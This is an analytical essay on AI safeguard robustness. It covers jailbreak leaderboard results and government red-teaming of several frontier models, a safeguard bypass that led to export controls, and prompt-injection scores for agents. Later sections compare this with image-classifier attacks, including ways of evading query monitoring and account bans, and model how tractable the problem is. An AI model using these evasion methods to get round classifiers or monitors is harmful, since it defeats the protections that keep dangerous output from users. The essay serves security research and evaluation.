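Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the effort in dollars. The FAR.AI team tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 in June and July 2026, as follows:

1. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums.
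2. A program combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled 500 more by hand.
3. They tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack that succeeded on at least half the requests in a domain advanced to 24 new ones, and if it again succeeded on half, to the full set of 72.
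4. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set for a domain.

Half of the requests stated a harmful aim openly. The rest were technical questions that had little innocent use and that outside experts had reviewed. Three automated judges decided whether each answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the expected harmful detail.

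| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, because no attack in the test broke either model. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the share of all such attacks that would work is probably below about 0.3%, but it could be far lower or zero. A larger test without a success would have raised the limit, so the figure partly reflects the size of the test. Still, a universal jailbreak of this kind, if one exists, probably costs at least 240 times as much to find on the two stronger models as on Grok 4.5.

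FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adjusts to the target's responses, because running an adaptive search for so many attacks and requests would cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. They also tested only chat, not agents, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

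Image researchers learned to distrust tests without adaptive attacks, so the two models that passed may be less robust than their results suggest. The evidence against the two that failed still holds, because adaptive attacks would have worked at least as well on them, and other developers already block the same attacks in their products.

Newer models were not always safer. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten biological jailbreaks that the expert attacks found in Grok 4.3, but in every other domain it had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The previous Claude and GPT models had none, and neither did their successors. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the Claude and GPT models to more than a year of repeated work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.

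### A model that passed one test and failed another

When AISI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, it found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026). Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. The jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

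FAR.AI tested the model the week after its launch, so it probably tested a version with those repairs. The difference between the attackers likely matters more. AISI's testers could adapt their attacks, and OpenAI gave them the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the monitor that screens conversations, and immediate verdicts from the classifiers, none of which a real attacker would have. FAR.AI used only attacks that were set in advance and that any customer could send.

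The two results are therefore compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol resists attacks assembled from public parts, but experts who can observe its defences can get past them in hours. Neither test measures how long the same experts would need if they couldn't observe the defences. AISI's test comes closer to following the rule that a defender should assume the attacker knows the defence, while FAR.AI's is closer to what an ordinary criminal would try.

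Results for the previous model, GPT-5.5, were similar. The Decoder reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model either. The expert time needed for cyber requests did not visibly rise between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by anything comparable to the 40-fold rise for biology, though "often within hours" is too vague for a close comparison.

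OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks, and after further repairs it solved 0%.

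The safeguards had stopped most of this attack before anyone repaired them, which most of the image defences re-evaluated in 2018 and 2020 failed to do. But the 0% applies to only one attack, and KataGo also learned to beat each adversary it trained against, then lost to the next. Automated attacks have got through deployed classifiers too, and in February 2026 AISI announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

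### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

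Anthropic says a safeguard failure prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government gave no specific details of its concern in its letter, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026), so the fullest public explanation comes from the company whose model the government had restricted.

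Anthropic considers the bypass minor. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argues that the bypass only allowed requests within that margin. On that view, the classifiers missed something they should have blocked, but the bypass didn't expose the abilities they were meant to guard.

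Anthropic still trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they agreed both were extraordinarily strong. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

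This was one narrow bypass that a developer repaired in under three weeks, so it reveals little about how robust Fable 5 is. It reveals more about the lack of an agreed standard, since the same finding was serious enough for a government to restrict a product and minor in the view of its developer. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no common way to rate jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun to draft one that scores four things:

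- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone else can obtain it.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak affects only part of this score. Even a jailbreak that took a lot of work to find becomes easy to obtain as soon as someone posts it online. The score also depends on what the jailbreak unlocks, which for an easily found one may be nothing beyond what a search engine would provide.

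### Where safeguards are weaker

Safeguards held up best against requests about biological weapons. AISI found jailbreaks much more easily for other requests, even on the same model, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. Developers build some monitors for a single subject, which leaves other subjects to the model's own refusals. AISI also suggests that subjects with few innocent uses are easier to guard. Cybersecurity has many innocent uses, because someone defending a program looks for the same flaws as someone attacking it.

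OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 support the same conclusion. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology material but only 80.6% of the cyber material, so the share they missed was nearly four times as large for cyber. Like Anthropic, OpenAI is less worried about narrow jailbreaks, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges. That offers little reassurance about universal jailbreaks, and AISI's remained effective through long tasks.

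Training may be closing some of the gap. OpenAI reports that its later model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests are OpenAI's own, and an attacker can still choose from the 8.5% of requests that the model doesn't refuse.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to safeguard. AISI found that users can remove a model's trained refusals with few resources and switch off any separate classifiers. Developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Timm and colleagues, for example, used a jailbroken copy of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of their harmful requests and sample answers.

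Layered classifiers cannot solve this problem, so some researchers instead remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this filtering worked well in open-weight protein models and did little damage to harmless abilities, but that further training by a user might undo it.

Weak safeguards on open models also limit what safeguards on closed ones can achieve. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag continues, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would keep a new cyber ability from attackers for only about that long. AISI considers the delay worthwhile because governments and companies can use the time to prepare.

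Agents, which use tools such as web search and email to carry out tasks, also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in what they read. The user may be innocent, so the developer cannot deter the attacker by banning the user's account. OpenAI tests its models against known prompt injection attacks, and the table gives the models' scores, where 100% is best. Connectors link a model to outside services, and function calls let it run other programs.

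| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Search and function calls | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | Not given | 91.0% |

This is rapid improvement, but the failure rate is still about 9% against the stronger attacks in the second row, so an attacker with eight independent tries would have a better than even chance of success. The perfect scores on connectors show only that the models resist known attacks. In August 2026 OpenAI added tests with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to discover new attacks.

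### Can anyone measure progress?

Rando and colleagues would give all these numbers little weight. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, presented at ICML in 2026, they argue that with language models the goal has no clear definition, strong attacks are hard to search for, and nobody can reliably repeat a test on a closed system. With image classifiers, by contrast, researchers can agree on a perturbation bound, follow the gradient to find strong attacks, and download a model to repeat someone else's test.

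The term "universal jailbreak" has no fixed meaning. FAR.AI required success on 75% of the requests in one domain, Anthropic's bounty programme used a set of eight questions, and OpenAI first asked its outside testers only for violations on "multiple examples". Counts of universal jailbreaks from these tests are therefore not comparable.

The results also depend heavily on how well testers search for attacks. About 6% of FAR.AI's random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those its expert assembled from the same techniques. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model, so a more careful search would probably have done better. The random search covered about 0.001% of the more than 100 million valid combinations of techniques.

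Closed systems change between tests, as they should when a developer fixes a weakness, but the changes make results hard to check. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them. The Decoder reports that a configuration problem in the version OpenAI had deployed kept AISI from verifying how well the final version worked. FAR.AI, with good reason, leaves the details of successful jailbreaks out of its public report and shares them only on request with governments, developers and established researchers.

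Automated judges add another source of error. Timm and colleagues compared their judges' verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but they missed 23.6% of the successes overall and 33% of those in biology.

Errors of this size can decide whether an attack passes the 75% threshold. If a jailbreak worked on 90% of requests, judges with these error rates would record a success on 69% of them on average (0.9 × 76.4% + 0.1 × 2.3%), and FAR.AI would not count it as universal. The miss rate is probably lower for strong jailbreaks, because most of the sample was split equally between responses the judges had passed and failed. Even so, the published counts are more likely to be too low than too high, and Grok 4.5's zero in biology may leave out some successes.

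FAR.AI responds to such doubts by measuring what an attack costs. Cost matters more to an attacker with limited money and skill than whether a perfect defence exists, and large differences in cost can be detected even with crude measurement. When Timm and colleagues calculated cost in other ways, the dollar amounts changed but the ranking of the models did not. The ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini also ranked similarly by vulnerability under random and expert attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Judges that miss a quarter of successful attacks could not by themselves explain the difference between 385 jailbreaks and none.

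This reply is convincing for comparisons but not for absolute claims. Rando and colleagues are right that nobody knows how close any of these tests comes to the strongest possible attack. But a buyer can choose between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 without knowing that, and a researcher can still find out whether layered defences make it harder to carry out attacks that take few resources. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade. The introduction to his Cognitive Revolution interview, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, describes him as fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently.

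A measured cost reflects the best method the testers had, so a new automated attack could lower it for every model at once. Attackers can also choose which model to attack, so for any task that Grok 4.5 does well enough, the relevant cost is $58, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on their own safeguards.

Developers can make attacks difficult again by fixing the flaws testers find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Until someone reports a jailbreak, the next user can repeat it with almost no effort, even if it took weeks to find.

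## How the two problems differ

Image classifiers and guarded chatbots both face people who choose inputs to make them fail, but researchers test the two under different rules. The table compares the standard image test with the tests of layered classifiers around a language model.

| | Image classifier under a pixel bound | Language model with layered classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | The full weights | Queries, sometimes with extra information about the safeguards |
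| Permitted changes | Each colour value may move by up to ε | Any text, of almost any length |
| What counts as a break | One wrong label on one picture | One strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain |
| What the defender may do | Label every picture, with fixed weights | Refuse, stop a reply halfway, keep logs, ban accounts, repair weaknesses |
| Errors tolerated | None: every failure lowers the score | Some narrow jailbreaks, but very few refusals of harmless requests |
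| Unit of measurement | Robust accuracy | The attacker's hours, attempts or dollars |

### Where the language problem is harder

Two of these differences make chatbots harder to defend. An image attacker is limited to a huge but exactly defined set of pictures, while a chatbot's attacker can write anything that fits in the prompt. Image defenses are also easier to test automatically, because changing each pixel by at most 8/255 usually leaves the correct label unchanged, so a program can grade the answers.

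No formula defines a harmful reply. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues) points out that people disagree about what is harmful and that developers train their models to follow different policies. Some tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although certain models do this even when nobody attacks them. A poor score may then reflect the developer's policy rather than a weakness under attack.

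Chatbot testers also lack a useful check from image research, where an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. Chatbot attackers already have no such limit, yet automated attacks often fail even against models without special defences, so a failed attack is poor evidence that a model is robust. Schwinn and colleagues doubt that outsiders will re-examine language defences as thoroughly as they did image defences, because each attempt takes far more computing and manual work.

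If the language problem is harder in these respects, the recent gains must have come from other differences in the table. One way to identify them is to apply the chatbot's rules to image classifiers, one at a time.

### Image attackers who can only send queries

Suppose the image attacker lacks the weights and sees only the classifier's label for each picture. The first attack for this situation needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) tested later attacks on an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The fastest, RayS, typically needed 328 queries to find a change of 8/255 that altered the label. Withholding the weights therefore does little to protect an undefended classifier.

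The number of queries can be a misleading measure of cost, however. On a website that screens uploads for nudity, a picture that passes the filter costs the attacker almost nothing, but one that the filter flags may cost the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore define the cost of an attack as

Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ the small cost of each, Q_flagged the number that the filter flags, and c_flagged the much larger extra cost of a flag. About three-quarters of the queries RayS made in their test would have raised a flag.

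They then redesigned the attack to raise fewer flags. RayS repeatedly searches the line between a picture that passes the filter and the original, which does not, to find where the filter's decision changes. Each search tries the midpoint, discards half of the line and repeats. With 1,000 possible positions, this takes about ten queries, half of which raise flags. The redesigned attack starts at the end that passes and moves one position at a time until it raises a flag, so a search can take 1,000 queries but raises only one flag. The same reasoning solves the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when there is only one egg to drop.

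The redesigned attack also stops early when a new direction is clearly better than the last. Across three image tasks, it reached a perturbation of 8/255 with 103 to 181 flagged queries, fewer than half as many as RayS, but it made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries as RayS did.

Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial nudity detector, using 200 pictures. It was harder to fool than the research models, probably because it accepted only whole-number colour values, which rules out very small steps. RayS typically triggered 172 flags before it reduced the change to a picture to 32/255, and the redesigned attack triggered 79. Changes of that size are visible but do not hide what the picture shows.

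The detector's owner did not penalise flagged queries, so the researchers estimated the penalty from Meta's published rules, which restrict an account for a day after seven violations. An attacker who abandoned each account once it was restricted would need about 25 accounts per picture with RayS and 12 with the redesigned attack. The cost would be modest for someone who can buy accounts in bulk.

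The defender is in a better position under ℓ2 bounds. The attacks that raised the fewest flags needed 350 to 1,400 times as many total queries as the original attacks, so a site that also limited total queries could make them impractical.

### Detecting the search

All these attacks send many slightly altered copies of one picture, which ordinary users rarely do. A defender can look for such sequences and block the account before the attack succeeds. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that simple detection methods can stop existing attacks this way, though not in every application.

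They blame the field's slow progress on rules that allow attackers too much and defenders too little. Their example is a published attack on a program that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker was a doctor or nurse who was assumed to have the program's weights. Even when the attacker had only partial knowledge, the attack used about 24,700 of a week's access records, whereas a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would know of 140. Under these rules a defence must be almost perfect, even though a real hospital could also notice someone probing its security software.

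This is a fair criticism of the threat model, but stopping existing attacks is a low standard. The ten detectors of 2017 also caught existing attacks, then did much worse once Carlini and Wagner targeted them. An attacker who knows about the monitoring can split the queries among several accounts or craft the image on a substitute model. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the second method raises no flags but succeeds less often, because the attacker has not fitted the changes to the real target. Monitoring can take away the attacker's most reliable method without making the classifier more robust.

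### Image classifiers that may abstain

A chatbot can refuse to answer, while the standard image test requires a label for every picture. *Playing it Safe* (2019) found little if any earlier work on robustness that treated abstaining as an option in its own right, despite many attempts to detect altered pictures. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that abstaining can help only to a limited extent.

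Suppose a detector labels an original picture correctly and, for every version within a distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Anyone with this detector can build an ordinary classifier that always answers and is robust up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the attacked picture, and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the picture, search for any picture within ε/2 that it accepts, and use that label.

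The search must succeed because the original picture is within ε/2 of the input. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε.

The search could take impossibly long, so the proof does not provide a practical classifier. It can still be used to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible, because nobody knows how to gain robustness just by using more computing on each picture. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. One detector had a reported accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45. The best result for a classifier at that distance was 30%.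 Most of the designers had not tested their detectors with adaptive attacks.

We can use the converse to estimate how much abstaining helps. In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outside photographs was about 79% accurate at 4/255. By the converse, this implies a slow detector that is about 79% robust at 8/255, where the best classifiers were right about two-thirds of the time. But this detector would also reject or mislabel about a fifth of unaltered pictures, while Anthropic's final system refuses about one in 2,000 requests.

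Being able to refuse evidently helps a chatbot more than it helps an image classifier, partly because Tramèr's proof that this help is limited depends on a distance between the original and the altered input. The proof does not cover even stickers placed on a picture, because the size of a sticker is not a distance in the mathematical sense. It does not carry over to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak has no original prompt that it must stay close to.

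The outputs also differ. An image classifier's output is a word such as "cat", which looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A harmful reply from a language model contains the dangerous instructions, so a second program can detect them and block the reply. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this advantage when discussing objections to their own position. An attacker can disguise the reply, as participants did with ciphers in Anthropic's public challenge, but must then get it past the screening programs and still end up with a usable answer.

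### A different standard for success

Tests of chatbots also use a different standard for what counts as a break. FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak is 75%. AutoAttack, treated as a single strategy, would fall far short of that against the best CIFAR-10 classifier, which it makes fail on only about a quarter of pictures even with full access to the weights. An ordinary classifier fails on nearly every picture, so adversarial training would look like a success by the chatbot standard.

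If we instead judge chatbots by the image standard, a single forbidden answer counts as a failure, and every system AISI has attacked fails. Much of the difference between the two records therefore comes from judging them by different standards.

The right standard depends on what the attacker needs. Someone who wants to post one obscene picture needs only one success and can try other pictures, so a filter that works 74% of the time would be of little use. The more lenient standard is suitable for judging defenses against the novice whom Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop, but not against an expert who needs only one missing fact.

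But a change of standard cannot explain all the progress. AISI and FAR.AI each compared systems under a fixed standard, so the large differences they found reflect the safeguards, although both samples were small.

### If the attacker had the weights

Attackers in the chatbot tests described so far never had the classifiers' weights, so the tests are not evidence of white-box robustness. If they did, the remaining protection would depend on where they ran the model. Someone with a complete copy on their own computer can switch the classifiers off, as AISI found with open-weight models.

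Suppose instead that the attacker has a copy to study but needs answers from the developer's live service. They could search for a jailbreak in private, with unlimited tries, and send only the finished prompt. Logs and bans would no longer slow the search, so the defence would depend on the robustness of the classifiers. These are also neural networks, and there is little reason to expect them to lack the usual weakness. Schwinn attacked the circuit-breaker models through their internal numbers and succeeded every time.

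Access to the weights might still help attackers less with text than with images, because gradients are a poorer guide to changes in text. The classifiers would probably lose much of their protection if attackers had the weights, but nobody can tell how much from tests in which attackers could only send queries.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to rely on secrets that are easy to replace and hard to extract. A developer can retrain a small classifier on new examples far more easily than it can replace the chat model, and extracting a useful copy of the classifier would take many queries, including flagged ones. Keeping the classifier's weights secret is therefore a reasonable defense as long as the developer would notice a theft.

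### Early calls for different rules

Several researchers had questioned the rules of the image problem before anyone tested layered classifiers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined what attackers can do in practice and described five situations:

- the attacker must make a change that nobody can distinguish from the original;
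- the attacker may change a given input visibly but must preserve its content, as when someone streams a boxing match illegally;
- the attacker may create any input that does not arouse suspicion;
- the attacker may create any input that carries a certain payload, such as an advertisement in spam or working malware;
- the attacker may use any input at all, as when someone tries to unlock a stolen phone.

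They found real examples of the last four but no convincing example of the first, which is the closest match to the pixel bound. Many papers warned that someone could subtly alter a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. But knocking the sign over or covering it with a bag would be easier, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the best-defended classifier of handwritten digits without limiting the size of the change. When they altered only the background, every digit stayed readable, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack, which drew a line across the digit at a random angle, required no knowledge of the classifier and typically succeeded within six queries. Training against changes within a pixel bound had not made the classifier generally resistant to visible changes.

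A defence may also cause more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so its value depends on how often attacks occur. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended classifier was better overall than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from an attacker of the expected kind. Chatbot developers face a similar calculation, since nearly all their users are harmless.

Four years later, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) found that little had changed. It reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% concerned computer vision and 80% used standard benchmarks. In recorded attacks, by contrast, attackers mostly guessed or used simple tricks.

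In practice, a model is also one part of a larger system, and users may not know whether, when or why that system acted. Researchers often assume instead that an attacker, such as a spammer on Facebook, faces one classifier and sees its output immediately. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence should be judged by how much it raises the attacker's costs, including losses from getting caught. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the engineering needed to produce many varied attacks costs more than finding an altered input that fools the model.

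FAR.AI's dollar estimates for jailbreaks follow the same reasoning. But past attacks may not predict future ones, because people have no reason to use a sophisticated attack while a simple one works. If defenders block the simple attacks, more attackers may use gradient-based ones, as Apruzzese and colleagues accept.

### In defence of small perturbations

Schwinn and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson from the image record. They want language researchers to study simpler problems than the real one, so that others can repeat and compare the results. One test might measure only whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which a program can recognise reliably. For another, researchers might train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a particular hidden input. Testers would then know that a successful attack exists, so if they failed to find it, they would know their search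 was too weak. Language testers currently have no such check.

They accept the objection that a defence might pass such a test and still fail in the real world, and the history of pixel bounds supports it. Goodfellow helped to introduce the small-perturbation problem. According to Gilmer and his co-authors, who include Goodfellow, the researchers who introduced it hoped that solutions to this toy problem would work elsewhere. But the best solutions trained directly for the score, and they did not carry over to other kinds of attack.

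The problem can still be useful as a test of a necessary condition. A classifier that recognised objects as reliably as people do would not change its answer because of differences that people cannot see. A classifier that fails the test therefore lacks this kind of reliability, though passing would not show that a system is secure.

Passing the pixel test is necessary only for worst-case robustness. A website can stop most abuse with a classifier that fails the test, provided that attackers cannot see its weights and lose accounts as they search for inputs that fool it. Someone protecting that website can reasonably ignore the record on the pixel test, but anyone who needs a model to be reliable even when the attacker has a copy of it has to take that record into account.

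The small-perturbation problem has also been valuable because its tests can be repeated, which let Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues show exactly which claims were wrong. Outsiders cannot yet check a guarded chatbot this way.

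## What long failure says about tractability

Researchers have tried for more than a decade to make image classifiers robust, and most of the defences that others re-examined failed. Anyone deciding whether to fund another attempt has to judge how much this history lowers the chance that it will succeed. Two simple models of how people solve problems give very different estimates.

### A problem of unknown difficulty

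*Prioritising under uncertainty*, an Oxford lecture by Cotton-Barratt (2014), presented simple ways to estimate the chance of solving a problem when nobody knows how hard it is. Cotton-Barratt's post on the mathematics gives fusion power and the Goldbach conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, as examples. People can't estimate the difficulty of either even to the nearest factor of ten.

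The model assumes a problem has a fixed difficulty, D. Spending less than D on it achieves nothing, and spending D solves it completely. Since nobody knows D, the model uses a log-uniform distribution, which spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so D is as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. Cotton-Barratt offers this as a rough approximation for cases where no tenfold range deserves more than about 30% of a person's belief.

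Let x be the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest. Before any work starts, the chance that z units of effort will be enough is ln(z/x) / ln(y/x). Once people have spent z without success, they can rule out every difficulty below z. The chance that the next unit solves the problem is then

1 / (z · ln(y/z)),

and the chance of a solution before total effort doubles is ln 2 / ln(y/z).

The number of papers is a crude measure of effort, but the only one that covers the whole period. The table assumes that solving the problem takes at most 10 million papers. Its second row uses the 13,697 papers on Carlini's list when updates to it stopped.

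| Papers without a solution | Chance of a solution within the next doubling | Chance that the next paper solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5% | 1 in 9,200 |
| 13,697 | 10.5% | 1 in 90,000 |

The chance of success over the next doubling of papers rises slightly, while the chance per paper falls about tenfold. The chance per paper matters more to a funder, because the next doubling now takes 13,697 papers instead of 1,000. At the recent rate of about 240 papers a month, that is almost five years of work by the whole field.

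The improvement comes entirely from the assumed cap. If a solution must come within 10 million papers, each failure narrows the range where it could be. With a cap of 100,000 papers, the chance of success in the next doubling would be 35%, and with a cap of a billion it would be 6%. Cotton-Barratt also describes a version without a cap, the Pareto distribution, in which the chance per unit of effort is α/z, where z is the effort so far and α reflects how hard such problems tend to be. Every doubling then has the same chance of success, however long people have failed. In both versions, the expected benefit of one more paper is roughly inversely proportional to the number already written.

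Neither version allows for an unsolvable problem, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges for the Pareto distribution. Someone who thinks the problem may be impossible can assign some probability to that. The next table does so, with one paper as the lowest plausible difficulty.

| Belief at the start that the problem is impossible | The same belief after 13,697 papers | Chance of a solution within the next doubling |
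|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 21% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 71% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 96% | 0.5% |

Someone who began with even odds would now be 71% confident that the problem is impossible. That is a modest change after more than a decade of work, because under the model even a solvable problem might take this long. The starting belief has a much larger effect on the result than the failures do.

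People usually know more about a problem than that it remains unsolved. For instance, nobody expects an extra $100 to deliver fusion power today, because they can see that it is far off. Cotton-Barratt also considers problems with a known but very slow solution, which puts extra probability at the top of the range of possible difficulty. Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate that 10^30 operations would match human accuracy resembles such a solution, although it rests on a long extrapolation.

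### Counting approaches instead of papers

The other model counts different ideas and ignores how much work went into each. Suppose that a problem is either solvable or not, with even odds, and that any approach to a solvable problem has a chance p of working. If the approaches are independent, the chance that the problem is solvable after n failures is

(1 − p)^n / ((1 − p)^n + 1).

With p = 20%, five failures reduce the chance that the problem is tractable from 50% to about 25%, and fifty reduce it to about 1 in 70,000. With a lower p, each failure is much less informative.

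| Chance that each approach works, if the problem is solvable | After 5 failures | After 30 failures | After 50 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 44% | 18% | 7% |
| 1% | 49% | 43% | 38% |

How much repeated failure lowers the chance that a problem is solvable also depends on how many independent approaches have failed. Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients. If we start with a 50% chance that the problem is solvable, and each independent approach has a 20% chance of working if it is, seven separate failures lower the chance that it is solvable to 17%. If the seven defences were versions of one mistake, they count as a single failure, which lowers it only to 44%.

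Thousands of papers on image defences may therefore amount to only a handful of approaches, such as detecting altered pictures, cleaning them before classification, adding randomness, training on attacked pictures, and building networks whose answers a program can certify. Someone else might split or merge some of these, but a count nearer to five than to fifty fits what Carlini and colleagues found when they read the defence papers, many of which were small variations on adversarial training. If that count is right, the long record of failure is moderate evidence that the problem is hard, but it is far from showing that nobody can solve it.

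An approach can also fail because people gave up too early. In the economics paper *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) studies a solver who can't tell a bad idea from a hard problem. Each approach is either valid or flawed. Effort on a flawed approach never produces a solution, while effort on a valid one produces a solution at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy.

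Suppose an approach starts with a 50% chance of being valid, and a year of work on it produces nothing. If valid approaches to this problem succeed at an average rate of two a year, the chance falls to 12%. If they succeed at a rate of one every five years, it is still 45%, because a valid approach would probably have failed for a year anyway. A researcher who believes the problem is easy should therefore drop the approach, while one who believes it is hard has reason to continue.

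When a second and third approach also fail, the problem is more likely to be hard, so the first approach looks more promising again. Wu proves that the best strategy alternates between new approaches and abandoned ones. A solver who knew the difficulty from the start would never return to an abandoned approach.

Robustness researchers went back to old ideas. Detection did badly against informed attackers in 2017, yet the classifiers around language models are detectors of a kind. Diffusion models later improved both adversarial training and randomised smoothing. These cases don't quite match Wu's model, because it keeps the available tools and the rules of the problem fixed, and here both changed. But they support Wu's warning against treating an abandoned approach as a refuted one.

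### Progress between failure and success

Both models treat a problem as either solved or unsolved, but the rise in the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to 74% is partial progress. Under the first model, those 30 points don't count as progress if a solution means near-perfect accuracy. Under the second, whether adversarial training counts as a success depends on whether the standard is perfection or any lasting gain.

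The approach model can allow for partial success, but this requires another guess. Suppose that four approaches fail outright and a fifth works partly, and that partial success is twice as likely when the problem is solvable as when it isn't. With p = 20%, the chance that the problem is solvable is about 45%, compared with 25% after five complete failures. Nobody knows whether two is the right ratio, because a method that reaches 74% may be on the way to a solution or may be approaching its limit.

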